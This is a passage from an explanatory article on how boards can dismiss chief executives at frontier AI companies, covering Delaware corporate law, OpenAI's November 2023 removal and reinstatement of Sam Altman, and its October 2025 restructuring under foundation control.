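# Board authority over executives at frontier AI companies with unusual governance

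## How a company normally removes its chief executive

A company's chief executive normally answers to a board of directors, which appoints and can dismiss them. The companies that build the most capable AI systems have changed this arrangement in different ways. A nonprofit foundation appoints the directors who oversee OpenAI. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of Anthropic's directors. At SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, and at Meta, the chief executive controls enough votes to decide who sits on the board. These executives decide what their companies train and release, and with what precautions, so people who own no shares also have an interest in who can overrule them.

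A board's legal power to dismiss a chief executive does not guarantee that the dismissal will last. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he was chief executive again in less than a week. Staff can threaten to leave, investors can object, and a dismissed founder may control the votes that elect the next board.

Most of the legal rules come from the state where a company incorporates. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are Delaware corporations. SpaceX has moved its incorporation to Texas, whose law differs on several points. The AI companies depart from the ordinary pattern set by Delaware's General Corporation Law.

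### From stockholders to directors to officers

In a Delaware company, the stockholders elect the directors, who make up the board. The board chooses the officers, the senior executives who work under it and run the business. The chief executive is an officer and usually also a director.

A company's charter, formally its certificate of incorporation, and its bylaws can adjust this pattern, with the charter taking precedence. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter VII. Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, each share carries one vote unless the charter provides otherwise. Directors are elected by plurality, meaning the candidates with the most votes win even if they receive less than half, unless the charter or bylaws set another rule. If the board delays the meeting to elect directors, any stockholder or director can ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to order one thirty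 days after the missed date, or thirteen months after the last meeting if no date was set.

Sections 141 and 142 of the Delaware Code set out the board's powers. Under section 141(a), the board manages the company's business or directs those who do, except where the statute or the charter provides otherwise. Under section 141(b), a majority of all directors makes a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. On a board of nine, five directors can hold a meeting, and three of them can vote to dismiss the chief executive. The bylaws may lower the quorum to a third of the board, in which case three directors could meet and two could dismiss the chief executive. The charter or the bylaws may also require more than a majority.

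Directors can dismiss a chief executive without a meeting only if every director consents, so a chief executive who sits on the board can block the dismissal by not signing. The board may instead delegate the decision to a committee, even one with a single member. A charter may also give some directors more than one vote each, so a majority of the directors does not always hold a majority of the votes.

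Section 142 is looser and does not specify who may remove an officer. It mentions removal only as one of the ways a term ends: an officer serves until a successor takes over or until an earlier resignation or removal. Officers are chosen as the bylaws prescribe or as the board determines, and the board fills a vacancy if the bylaws have no rule for it.

On 7 July 2014, John Gorman, the majority stockholder of Westech, signed a stockholder consent that purported to amend the bylaws so that stockholders could remove and replace officers, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's opinion in *Gorman v. Salamone*. He wanted to remove the chief executive, Salamone, and relied on section 142(b), which lets bylaws prescribe how a company chooses its officers. Vice Chancellor John Noble did not accept that a rule about choosing officers settles who may remove them, as JD Supra's *Does the Power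 to Choose Not Include* recounts. He struck the bylaw down on 31 July 2015 because stockholders with such a power would be making "substantive business decisions" that belong to the directors, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Gorman v. Salamone* (2015), a law firm's note on the ruling. The limit applies to bylaws, and a charter can expressly reserve the removal of officers for stockholders, according to Hodgson Russ' *Gorman v. Salamone*, another firm's account.

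A majority owner who wants to remove a chief executive has to act through the board, by voting out the directors and electing new ones who can dismiss the executive. This may be little more than a formality for an owner with a clear majority. But the new directors owe their duties to the company and its stockholders as a whole, and they can decline to dismiss the executive.

### Losing the job, the seat and the votes

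Dismissal as an officer ends a job. It does not take the person off the board, and it leaves their shares alone.

Ordinarily, only stockholders can take away a chief executive's board seat. Directors cannot remove a fellow director, a rule the Court of Chancery repeated in *Kurtz v. Holbrook* in 2010, as Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* notes. Under section 141(k), the holders of a majority of the shares entitled to vote may remove any director, or the whole board, with or without cause. This requires a majority of all eligible votes, which is harder to reach than a plurality of the votes cast at a meeting. "Cause" broadly means serious misconduct or neglect, not a disagreement over policy. Where the charter gives one class of stock the right to elect particular directors, only that class votes on removing them without cause. This rule matters at companies where a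 foundation or trust holds such a class.

A court can also remove a director, but only in rare cases. The director must already have been convicted of a felony connected with their duties, or be subject to a judgment that they were disloyal to the company. The Court of Chancery must then find that the director acted in bad faith and that removal is necessary to prevent irreparable harm.

Voting power is the hardest of the three to take away because it comes with the shares, and the board cannot cancel it by resolution. An amendment that would damage the special rights of a class of stock needs the approval of that class, so a founder who owns most of a high-vote class can block it.

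A founder who is chief executive, sits on the board and holds 60% of the votes may be able to reverse a lawful dismissal by the other directors within days. Unless the charter forbids it, section 228 lets the holders of enough votes act by signing a written consent, with no meeting or advance notice. If nothing else protects the directors, the founder can sign consents that remove them and fill their seats with allies, who can then reappoint the founder as chief executive. If the two sides disagree about who holds which office, a stockholder, a director or the officer whose title is in dispute can ask the Court of Chancery to decide under section 225.

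### Where a protection is written

How well a rule protects a chief executive, or a board, depends on which document contains it and who can rewrite that document.

| Where the rule sits | Who can change it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware statute | The state legislature | Many rules are only defaults, which a charter or bylaw may replace |
| Charter | The board proposes a change and stockholders approve it | No conflict with Delaware law |
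| Bylaws | Stockholders, and also the board if the charter allows it | No conflict with the law or the charter |
| Stockholder agreement | The people and companies that signed it | If the company signed, no term that would be unlawful in a charter |
| Employment contract | The company and the executive | Any authority it gives the executive stays subject to the board's |

Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter VIII. Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation*, in the text in force since 1 August 2026, most charter amendments need a board resolution and then a majority of the outstanding votes. Because the board and stockholders must both approve, a charter protection that suits the board or the founder tends to stay. Bylaws are easier to change. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter I. Formation* gives stockholders a power to amend them that the charter cannot take away, even if the charter also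 lets the board amend them. If stockholders adopt a bylaw that sets the vote required to elect directors, the board may not repeal it.

Stockholder agreements come in two kinds. In the first, stockholders promise one another to vote their shares in a certain way, for instance to elect a named person. In the second, the company promises a stockholder that the board will not do certain things without the stockholder's approval. Contracts of the second kind have been litigated repeatedly since at least 2022. An employment contract does much less to keep an executive in office. It mostly covers money, including severance, the pay or shares that an executive receives on being dismissed.

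### Anti-takeover provisions

An anti-takeover provision is any rule that makes it harder for outsiders or unhappy stockholders to gain control of the board. Companies adopt several together, and they work best that way.

A staggered board consists of groups of directors whose terms end in different years. Delaware allows up to three groups. The charter, an initial bylaw or a bylaw that stockholders adopt can create them, so a board cannot later stagger itself by amending the bylaws on its own. Suppose a board has nine seats in three groups of three, and an opponent of the chief executive wants a majority of five. Winning every open seat gives the opponent three seats at the first annual meeting and six after the second. The opponent therefore needs two elections, about a year apart, and one who starts the day after an annual meeting waits nearly two years. On an ordinary board, the opponent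 could win all nine seats in one election.

That count assumes that every sitting director is hostile and that the board stays at nine. An opponent who already has two allies among the directors not up for election would need only one meeting to gain three more seats and a majority of five. But the board could also grow. Unless the charter or bylaws provide otherwise, directors in office may fill newly created seats themselves. If the board can set its own size, it could add three seats to the group whose election comes last, and the opponent's six directors would then hold only half of twelve seats. Delaware judges closely examine rule changes that directors make during a contest and might well undo this one, but the opponent would have to sue.

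Staggering would achieve little if stockholders could throw out the remaining directors between elections. For that reason section 141(k) has an exception: when a board is staggered, stockholders may remove directors only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise. (There is a second exception, for companies with cumulative voting, where stockholders may pile all their votes on one candidate.)

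Some of the statute's rules apply even when stockholders have approved a charter that says otherwise. Jones Day's *Delaware Court of Chancery Invalidates For-Cause Removal Requirement for Unclassified Boards* (2016) describes one example, VAALCO Energy. The company gave up its staggered board in 2009 but, whether by design or not, left in its charter the rule that stockholders could remove directors only for cause. In November 2015 a group of activist investors began collecting written consents to replace a majority of the board, and the directors announced that any such removal would be null and void. On 21 December 2015 Vice Chancellor J. Travis Laster ruled that the company could not keep the for-cause rule without a staggered board. Richards, Layton & Finger's *In re Vaalco Energy, Inc. Stockholder Litigation* (2016) records that the ruling struck out both the charter provision and the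 matching bylaw. According to Olshan's *Delaware Right to Remove Directors*, VAALCO had argued in its brief that potentially 175 other companies had similar documents.

A supermajority is a required vote above one half, such as two thirds or 85%. If removing a director takes 85% of the votes, holders of a little over 15% can prevent it. In 2009 the board of Nutrisystem, a diet company, adopted bylaws under which stockholders could remove a director only for cause and only by a two-thirds vote. After the VAALCO ruling, the board dropped the for-cause requirement but kept the two-thirds vote, as described in Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Court Invalidates Supermajority Bylaw to Remove Directors Without Cause* (2017). In *Frechter v. Zier* (2017), the Court of Chancery struck down the two-thirds requirement because the statute lets a majority remove directors, and a bylaw may not require more.

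The same two-thirds rule would be more likely to survive in a charter than in Nutrisystem's bylaws, because section 102(b)(4) expressly permits a charter to require a larger vote than the statute does for any corporate action, by stockholders or by directors. VAALCO leaves some doubt, however. A valid charter supermajority is also very hard to remove, since under section 242(b)(4) only the same supermajority can repeal it. For example, holders of 84% of the votes could not abolish an 85% rule. This protection covers supermajority requirements for board votes as well as stockholder votes, but not those that appear only in the bylaws.

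Other provisions limit what stockholders can do between annual meetings. Only the board can call a special meeting unless the charter or bylaws authorize someone else to. Stockholders can also act by written consent, without a meeting, unless the charter prohibits it. If they can neither call a special meeting nor act by written consent, stockholders who oppose the board must wait for the annual meeting.

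These anti-takeover provisions protect whoever is on the board. If a company has a staggered board, allows directors to be removed only for cause and bars shareholders from acting by written consent, directors who dismiss a founder with 60% of the votes are fairly safe until the next annual meeting, and most of them until the one after. Where the board is loyal to the chief executive, the same provisions keep the chief executive in place. Whether they protect management therefore depends on who chose the board.

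Dual-class stock can remove the threat altogether, not just delay it. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter V. Stock and Dividends* allows a charter to create classes of stock with full, limited or no voting powers. Suppose a company has 100 shares. A founder owns ten that carry ten votes each, and everyone else's shares carry one vote each. The founder then has 100 of the 190 votes, or about 53%, with a tenth of the shares. Where the statute refers to a majority of shares, it means a majority of votes. Some charters include a sunset, a date or condition on which the extra votes end. Without one, the founder can lose control only by selling or converting the shares or agreeing to a change.

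### Contracts that bind the board

Founders who expect to sell shares can also sign a contract, shortly before a stock market listing, that requires the company to get their approval for certain decisions. Laster (2026), in *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc.*, describes a clear example at Goosehead Insurance, which went public in 2018. The founders and a few other early owners gained the right to approve any hiring, termination or replacement of the chief executive, along with mergers, large share issues and changes to the charter. They could also designate the nominees for a majority of the board. These rights lasted as long as the group held 10% of the stock, and the group kept them after its share sales left it with less than half of the votes. In September 2022 the company made the founders' thirty-year-old son its chief financial officer. The share price fell by more than 21% in a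 day, and a stockholder sued.

The leading case on such contracts concerned Moelis & Co., an investment bank whose founder, Ken Moelis, had a similar agreement. In February 2024 Laster held that eighteen approval requirements in it were void because they violated section 141(a) by taking from the board powers that the statute reserves for the board. Later that year, in *Wagner v. BRP*, Laster reached the same view of a contract at BRP Group. That contract included a veto over hiring and firing senior officers. Hogan Lovells' *Wagner v. BRP* explains that the judge also faulted the veto under section 142, because neither the statute, the charter nor the bylaws allowed an outside party to control those decisions.

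The legislature quickly passed section 122(18), now part of the Delaware Code's *Subchapter II. Powers*. Despite section 141(a), it lets a company agree by contract with current or prospective stockholders that it will not take specified actions, or will seek someone's consent first. The board decides what the company should get in return, and the section does not require a stockholder vote. It took effect on 1 August 2024 and also applied to older agreements, but not to lawsuits already under way, according to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses and Vacates Moelis as Time-Barred* (2026).

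The pending lawsuits then ended in the founders' favour, on a narrower ground. On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis decision. *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026) sets out the reasoning. A void act can never be made valid, whereas a voidable act stands until somebody challenges it successfully, and the company may defend it on grounds such as unreasonable delay. Moelis could have put the same approval rights in its charter, so the justices held that they were voidable at worst, and the plaintiff had waited nine years to sue. The justices did not decide whether the contract violated section 141(a). They also reversed the second ruling and sent that case back in *BRP Group, Inc. v. Wagner* (2026), an order of 7 May.

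Laster approved a settlement of the Goosehead suit on 30 June 2026. The settlement removed the hiring, termination and replacement of senior officers from the list of decisions that need the founders' approval. It also lets the board act without approval on the remaining items if it reasonably determines that its duties require this. LexBlog's *Chancery's Deep Doctrinal Dive into the Definition of Voidable v. Void Corporate* (2026), a practitioner's summary of the opinion, reports that Laster reads the Moelis reversal as an implicit rejection of the idea that the board has some core power that even the charter cannot limit. Laster also expects the consequences for section 141(a) to be hard to predict. By the same logic, a bylaw like Gorman's, which might have been lawful in a charter, could perhaps stand if nobody sued in time.

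The law is clearer for new agreements, in which a board may promise a founder or large investor that it will not dismiss the chief executive without the founder's or investor's consent. The promise is unenforceable if it contradicts the charter, or if Delaware law would forbid the same term in a charter. A contract that stopped stockholders from removing the directors of an unstaggered board without cause would presumably be unenforceable for the same reason that VAALCO's charter provision was invalid. Stockholders with a proper purpose can demand to inspect such contracts. The public does not have this right under Delaware law, so outsiders may not know that a private company has one of these contracts.

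### What public benefit status changes

OpenAI Group, which runs OpenAI's business, and Anthropic are public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose charters state a public purpose. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, a PBC's directors must balance that purpose, the stockholders' financial interests, and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. Everything described so far still applies to PBCs, so stockholders elect the directors, a majority of the board can dismiss the chief executive, and the same anti-takeover provisions are available.

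The balancing duty gives directors room to act on the public purpose but puts very little pressure on them to do so. A director satisfies it with a decision that is informed, free of personal interest and not so bad that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Without a conflict of interest, failing to strike the balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the charter provides otherwise, which usually protects directors from paying damages. A PBC board that dismissed a commercially successful chief executive over safety, and saw the company's value fall, would have a good answer to angry stockholders, as would a board that weighed the same facts and kept the executive.

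Only stockholders can sue the directors over how they balance competing interests. The public, employees and customers cannot, because the company's public benefit status does not give the directors a duty to them. Under section 367, the stockholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares. At a private company worth $500 billion, that is a stake of about $10 billion, which only a handful of founders and very large investors are likely to hold. If the company is listed on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less, so a listing would reduce the required stake from about $10 billion to $2 million. The plaintiffs would still have to show that the directors' decision fell below the lenient standard.

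## OpenAI in November 2023: a dismissal that lasted less than a week

In November 2023 no stockholder could vote OpenAI's directors out, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, had only one vote, as a member of the board. The directors could dismiss him by a simple majority and did so on 17 November. By the night of 21 November they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four who had voted for the dismissal were giving up their seats.

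### Six directors and no stockholders

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a business beneath the nonprofit where investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap. OpenAI, Inc., a Delaware nonprofit corporation, was at the top of the structure, and OpenAI Global, LLC, below it, raised outside money and sold products, according to an analysis lawyers wrote for LegalTech News soon after the crisis. Delaware applies most of its corporation law to nonprofits, but a nonprofit has no stockholders. OpenAI's directors chose their own colleagues and successors, and investors in the business had no vote on who sat on the nonprofit's board.

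Unlike a founder with most of the votes, Altman could not respond to a dismissal by replacing the directors. The board could also remove him as a director, a power that ordinarily belongs to stockholders.

The board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI. Altman was chief executive, Greg Brockman was president and Ilya Sutskever was chief scientist. The other three were outside directors. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner worked at a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security. A majority required four votes, so the outside directors needed one insider to dismiss Altman, and Sutskever joined them.

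The board had nine directors at the start of 2023. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, Shivon Zilis, an executive at Elon Musk's company Neuralink, and Will Hurd, a former congressman, left during the year, and the board did not replace them. With nine directors, the four who voted to remove Altman would have been one vote short of a majority. Sutskever testified on 1 October 2025 that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year but had not thought it feasible (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). He was waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and the three departures left one in place.

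The majority was fragile. In October 2023 Toner published an article that, as Sutskever recalled it, criticised OpenAI and praised its rival Anthropic. Sutskever discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave the board and at one point supported her leaving. If Toner had left, the other three could still have outvoted Altman and Brockman, but a successor friendly to Altman would have split the board three to three.

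*Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that on 16 November the four directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Without a meeting, all six directors would have had to sign. But *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) mentions a meeting that Brockman did not attend, and four directors would have been both a quorum and a majority at a properly called meeting. Nobody sued over the procedure, so no court examined it. The four directors were exactly two thirds of the board, so their vote would also have met a two-thirds requirement like the one OpenAI adopted in October 2025.

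### Friday to Tuesday

The directors told Murati of the decision on Thursday night. On Friday 17 November, she called Satya Nadella, chief executive of OpenAI's largest investor, Microsoft, ten to fifteen minutes before Altman heard the news. These details come from court exhibits released in January 2026 and reviewed by GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site. The board told Altman at noon in California, and the announcement went online immediately. OpenAI (2023) said a board review had found that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its work. The announcement gave no example. It said Brockman would step down as chair of the board but stay at the company. Brockman resigned within hours, as did Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a few other researchers.

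By Saturday the press was reporting that the board, under pressure from investors and staff, wanted Altman and Brockman back. Nadella texted Altman that morning about "one idea". By the evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., ready to file on Monday.

The directors were also discussing a merger with Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. Sutskever testified that the proposal would have put Anthropic in charge of the combined company, and that the board held a call about it that weekend with Anthropic founders Dario and Daniela Amodei. He did not know which side had approached the other first. He said the other directors were "a lot more supportive" than he was, Toner most of all. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost immediately. The Marketing AI Institute reports that Toner has publicly denied setting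 up the call and denied that the other directors supported a merger. Sutskever and Toner agree that the call took place, but no record of it has resolved their disagreement.

On Sunday the negotiations over Altman's return failed. D'Angelo wanted a new board that the existing directors could accept, and Altman told Murati that neither he nor Nadella could accept D'Angelo's offer. Murati told Altman that the directors were convinced of their decision and had explained all their reasons. He asked why they had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back", and she replied that they wanted a new chief executive in place that night. Murati, as interim chief executive, had meanwhile rehired Altman, and her texts with him suggest D'Angelo knew, but only the board could make Altman chief executive again. The directors instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch,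 and said in a statement that they stood by the dismissal. Late that night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman, Brockman and others from OpenAI.

The employees' letter followed on Monday 20 November. The signers said they might resign and join Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and Brockman and then resigned. They also asked for two new lead independent directors and named Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and Hurd, who had left OpenAI's board that summer. According to the letter, Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone. Fan and Nguyen put the signatures that day at nearly 670 out of 700 employees. Field gives a later total of more than 750, while a Chinese account of a Bloomberg interview with Murati, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), gives over 700 out of about 770. On any of these counts, more than nine in ten employees signed. Murati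 signed first, and Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier, also signed.

On Tuesday Altman, Nadella and two other Microsoft executives discussed possible directors by text message. GeekWire later reported, from an uncensored copy of the messages, that Nadella objected to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, who had sat on Amazon's board. By evening Altman was proposing a board of Taylor, D'Angelo and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thought Summers was too unpredictable to be trusted with Altman's future. Altman disliked the terms but was willing to accept them to save the company.

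Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return. In a statement on Microsoft's website, Altman said he looked forward to returning with the new board and Nadella's support (Microsoft, 2023). He became chief executive again and Brockman president, but neither regained his board seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor and Summers joined, with Taylor as chair. The new directors were to oversee an outside review of the dismissal, and Altman accepted this as part of the deal.

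### Legal rights and leverage

Employees had no legal say over who ran OpenAI, but they could quit, and California, where the company is based, does not enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. One resignation would have made little difference to the board, but several hundred at once could have left the company without most of its staff. The letter did not commit anyone to leave, and nobody knows how many would have gone. Microsoft's offer of jobs made the threat much easier to believe, because the signers could move there together.

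Microsoft had legal rights over OpenAI, but they did not cover the dismissal of a chief executive. According to an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, investors in the business had to approve changes to its structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Microsoft had put in 85% of the investors' money at the time, which gave it an effective veto. The approval rights still applied in 2025, so Microsoft could probably have blocked a merger with Anthropic. It had no seat on the nonprofit's board, and one of its executives testified that it had "zero voting rights".

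Microsoft had a lot of leverage because OpenAI ran its models on Microsoft's computers and Microsoft held a licence to the technology. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that Nadella told the court Microsoft would have kept its position if OpenAI had collapsed. Microsoft estimated that taking on OpenAI's staff would cost about $25 billion, enough to match their pay and the shares they had not yet earned. Few other companies could have made such an offer over a weekend.

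Nadella also had leverage through his influence over the choice of new directors. Neither of the candidates he opposed joined the board, while Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom he had suggested, became a director in March 2024. According to another GeekWire report from the trial, Nadella said that Altman and other insiders had asked for his opinions and that the board could have ignored them. The board did have the legal right to do so.

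The planned share sale gave employees a financial reason to want Altman back. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a price valuing OpenAI at $86 billion, and the staff had few other ways to sell. The dismissal halted the sale, and Altman's return allowed it to resume. The buyers had no right to choose OpenAI's chief executive, but they could decline to buy. The signatures on the letter demanding Altman's return do not show how many employees signed out of loyalty to him, for the money, or out of fear for their jobs.

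The directors also depended on other executives to run the company. They could choose an interim chief executive, but they could not make that person defend the dismissal. Murati worked to reverse it. Shear threatened to resign unless the board produced evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

Nobody on the other side had the legal power to force the directors to reinstate Altman or resign, so both steps required the directors' agreement. They could have refused and kept their seats, though most of the staff might then have left.

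It is less clear whether the law allowed them to go that far. Sutskever testified that when the executives warned at a meeting that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, contrary to its mission, Toner answered that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. The lawyers in LegalTech News doubted that directors may put the interests of humanity so far above those of investors and employees. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers had hired as an expert at $1,500 an hour, testified that a nonprofit board exists to pursue a mission and that it is appropriate to discharge a chief executive who does not advance it, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports. The two positions could both be right, since a board may be entitled to dismiss a chief executive for the sake of the mission without being entitled to let the organisation collapse. No court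 has ruled on the point.

### What the directors and executives said later

Much of what is now public about the dismissal comes from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft. Musk, a co-founder and early donor, claimed that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose by becoming a business. On 18 May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to side with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The verdict does not settle whether the board was right to dismiss Altman, because Musk's claims did not depend on that question.

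The most detailed document behind the dismissal was a 52-page memo that Sutskever wrote for the three outside directors. It accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever sent it by disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he believed Altman would find a way to stop the discussions. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati.

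Sutskever had checked very little of the memo. It repeated a claim that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, a start-up investor, for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, but he never asked Lightcap about it. The memo suggested several people for the directors to interview, but Sutskever did not know whether the directors had followed this up. One of the more serious charges was that Altman had lied about whether the GPT-4 Turbo model needed a safety review. Sutskever admitted in 2025 that he did not know whether the review had taken place. The deposition shows that the board's file was weaker than its length suggests, though it does not show that the charges were false.

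The outside directors had their own reasons for dismissing Altman. In recorded testimony played in May 2026, McCauley described concerns about resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior staff. McCauley said the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could believe what Altman told them. According to GeekWire, McCauley and Toner both learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from social media. McCauley found it extremely concerning that a major release could happen without the board's knowledge. Toner was not surprised, because the board was often poorly informed. Altman said that the directors had talked for months about a chat product and that the release was a research preview of existing technology, but conceded that the board probably got no email about it.

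The witnesses directly disagree about Altman's honesty. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that Altman testified that there had been misunderstandings but no attempt to deceive the board, and that he called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal". Murati said under oath that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Murati had argued for Altman's return and helped bring him back, so her criticism is harder to dismiss as the complaint of someone who wanted him gone.

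Toner testified that the concerns Murati and Sutskever raised had materially advanced the board's own. But Toner said that after the dismissal Murati was "strikingly unsupportive" and had no interest in telling the staff about those conversations. According to Toner, Murati was watching for which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati described the same days very differently at a Bloomberg conference in June 2026, saying that OpenAI would probably have broken up if Altman had not returned and that it had been clear throughout what needed doing. Both accounts could be accurate, since a person can think a chief executive manages badly and still think that a sudden dismissal will ruin the company.

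The witnesses also differ on whether the dispute was about AI safety. McCauley linked the board's doubts about its oversight to the higher safety stakes ahead. Sutskever said at trial that Altman's conduct did not help create an environment in which AI could be developed safely. Murati called the concerns "completely management related". Nadella did not think safety was the problem either. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of the candidates Nadella had suggested came from a safety background, Nadella answered that the board needed the maturity to keep OpenAI from blowing up.

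The law firm WilmerHale, which Taylor and Summers hired after Altman's return, conducted the only formal inquiry. OpenAI published a summary on 8 March 2024 but not the full report. WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board, not from concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It concluded that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required removal. It also found that the directors had moved quickly, without conducting a full inquiry, warning important partners or letting Altman respond.

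The review found that the former directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman but did not have to use it. Its independence is open to some question because the directors who commissioned it had joined the board under the deal that restored Altman. Sutskever, whom the firm interviewed, knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers but felt too far removed from the process to judge its integrity. The review and McCauley may disagree less about safety than they appear to, because when directors cannot believe what a chief executive tells them about safety procedures, the loss of trust is also a safety concern.

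Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after the review finished. He had been off it for less than four months. Sutskever left OpenAI that May.

### Powerless or unprepared

One reading of these events is that a board's formal authority is worthless once staff and investors oppose it. The board had about as much legal freedom as a board can have, yet gave way in under five days. LegalTech News draws this lesson, contrasting the board's legal power with the real power Altman had through employees, investors and friends in Silicon Valley.

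But the terms of Altman's return suggest that the board's formal authority still mattered. Altman did not get the board he wanted. D'Angelo, who had voted for the dismissal, kept his seat, while Altman and Brockman lost theirs. They also had to accept an investigation overseen by directors they did not control, which Microsoft's president considered a real danger to Altman. The directors could get these terms only because nobody could remove them without their agreement. But the concessions did not last, and the directors did not achieve their original aim of removing Altman.

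The pressure on the board was unusually strong. Employees stood to make a lot of money from a share sale that was about to close, and Microsoft, which had the computing power, the money and a licence to OpenAI's technology, was ready to hire all of them. A board would face less pressure if its company's employees had already sold shares, or if the company's largest partner would not hire them. OpenAI was also small enough for almost the whole company to sign one letter in a day or so.

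The other reading is that the board prepared poorly. Sutskever, who was part of it, said the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced in board matters. The directors chose an interim chief executive who had less than a day's notice and had not promised to defend the decision, and they gave their largest partner only a few minutes' warning. Nadella called the handling "amateur city" and said that even afterwards the directors gave no specific explanation beyond their statement about candour. With no details from the board, Altman's supporters gave staff their own explanation. McCauley heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them of "an evil coup".

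Better preparation would have been harder than this criticism implies. Interviewing more people, consulting Microsoft or talking longer with Murati would each have made Altman more likely to hear of the plan. He could then have appealed to staff and investors before the vote, or won over Sutskever, whose vote the board needed for a majority. Sutskever changed sides within three days of the dismissal. The board needed secrecy to dismiss Altman, but this left it with almost no allies once the dismissal was public.

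A fuller explanation probably would not have won over the employees either. Murati and Sutskever knew the case against Altman better than anyone else on the staff, and they signed the letter anyway. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way and did not want OpenAI destroyed. Since the evidence did not keep Sutskever, who had written it up, on the board's side, it might not have persuaded several hundred people whose shares were about to be worth a lot of money. Murati's support could have made more difference. If she had told the staff on Friday afternoon, as interim chief executive, that the complaints were true and that some of them were her own, employees would have had a reason to wait, and Microsoft would have had someone at OpenAI to work with other than Altman.

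The second reading explains much of why the board lost so quickly, but it does not show that a well-run board would have won, since which board was in charge would not have changed Microsoft's offer or the $86 billion sale. If the directors had waited for the sale to close, employees would have had less to lose by accepting a new chief executive, but Altman would have had more time to discover the plan to dismiss him.

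## OpenAI since October 2025: foundation control and a two-thirds vote

In 2023 one nonprofit board oversaw all of OpenAI, and four of its six members could dismiss the chief executive. Two boards have shared oversight since 28 October 2025, when OpenAI completed a restructuring called the recapitalization. The nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that runs the business. Those directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive. All of them, including Sam Altman, also sit on the Foundation's board, which has two other members.

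### How the Foundation keeps control

OpenAI's first restructuring plan, from December 2024, put the new corporation in charge of the business and left the nonprofit with charitable projects in health care, education and science. *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board* (Nolan, 2025) reports that two months later the company was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, which would help fend off a takeover by Elon Musk. In a letter of 15 May to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. State attorneys general supervise charities, so Rob Bonta of California and Kathy Jennings of Delaware could have challenged the restructuring. In late October 2025 each agreed not to object, on conditions.

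The conditions treat appointing directors and removing them differently. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, gives the Foundation's board the "sole power and authority" to appoint OpenAI Group's directors, but only "the power and authority" to remove them. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) makes the same distinction in its summary of Delaware's terms.

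Only the OpenAI Foundation can appoint OpenAI Group's directors, but it shares the power to remove them. The company's charter, filed on 28 October 2025, also lets stockholders remove a director by a two-thirds vote, as Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out. (Not For Private Gain is a campaign by a former OpenAI employee and lawyers from two AI safety groups.) Stockholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. This gives investors more power than Delaware's default, under which only the class of stock that elects a director votes on removing that director without cause.

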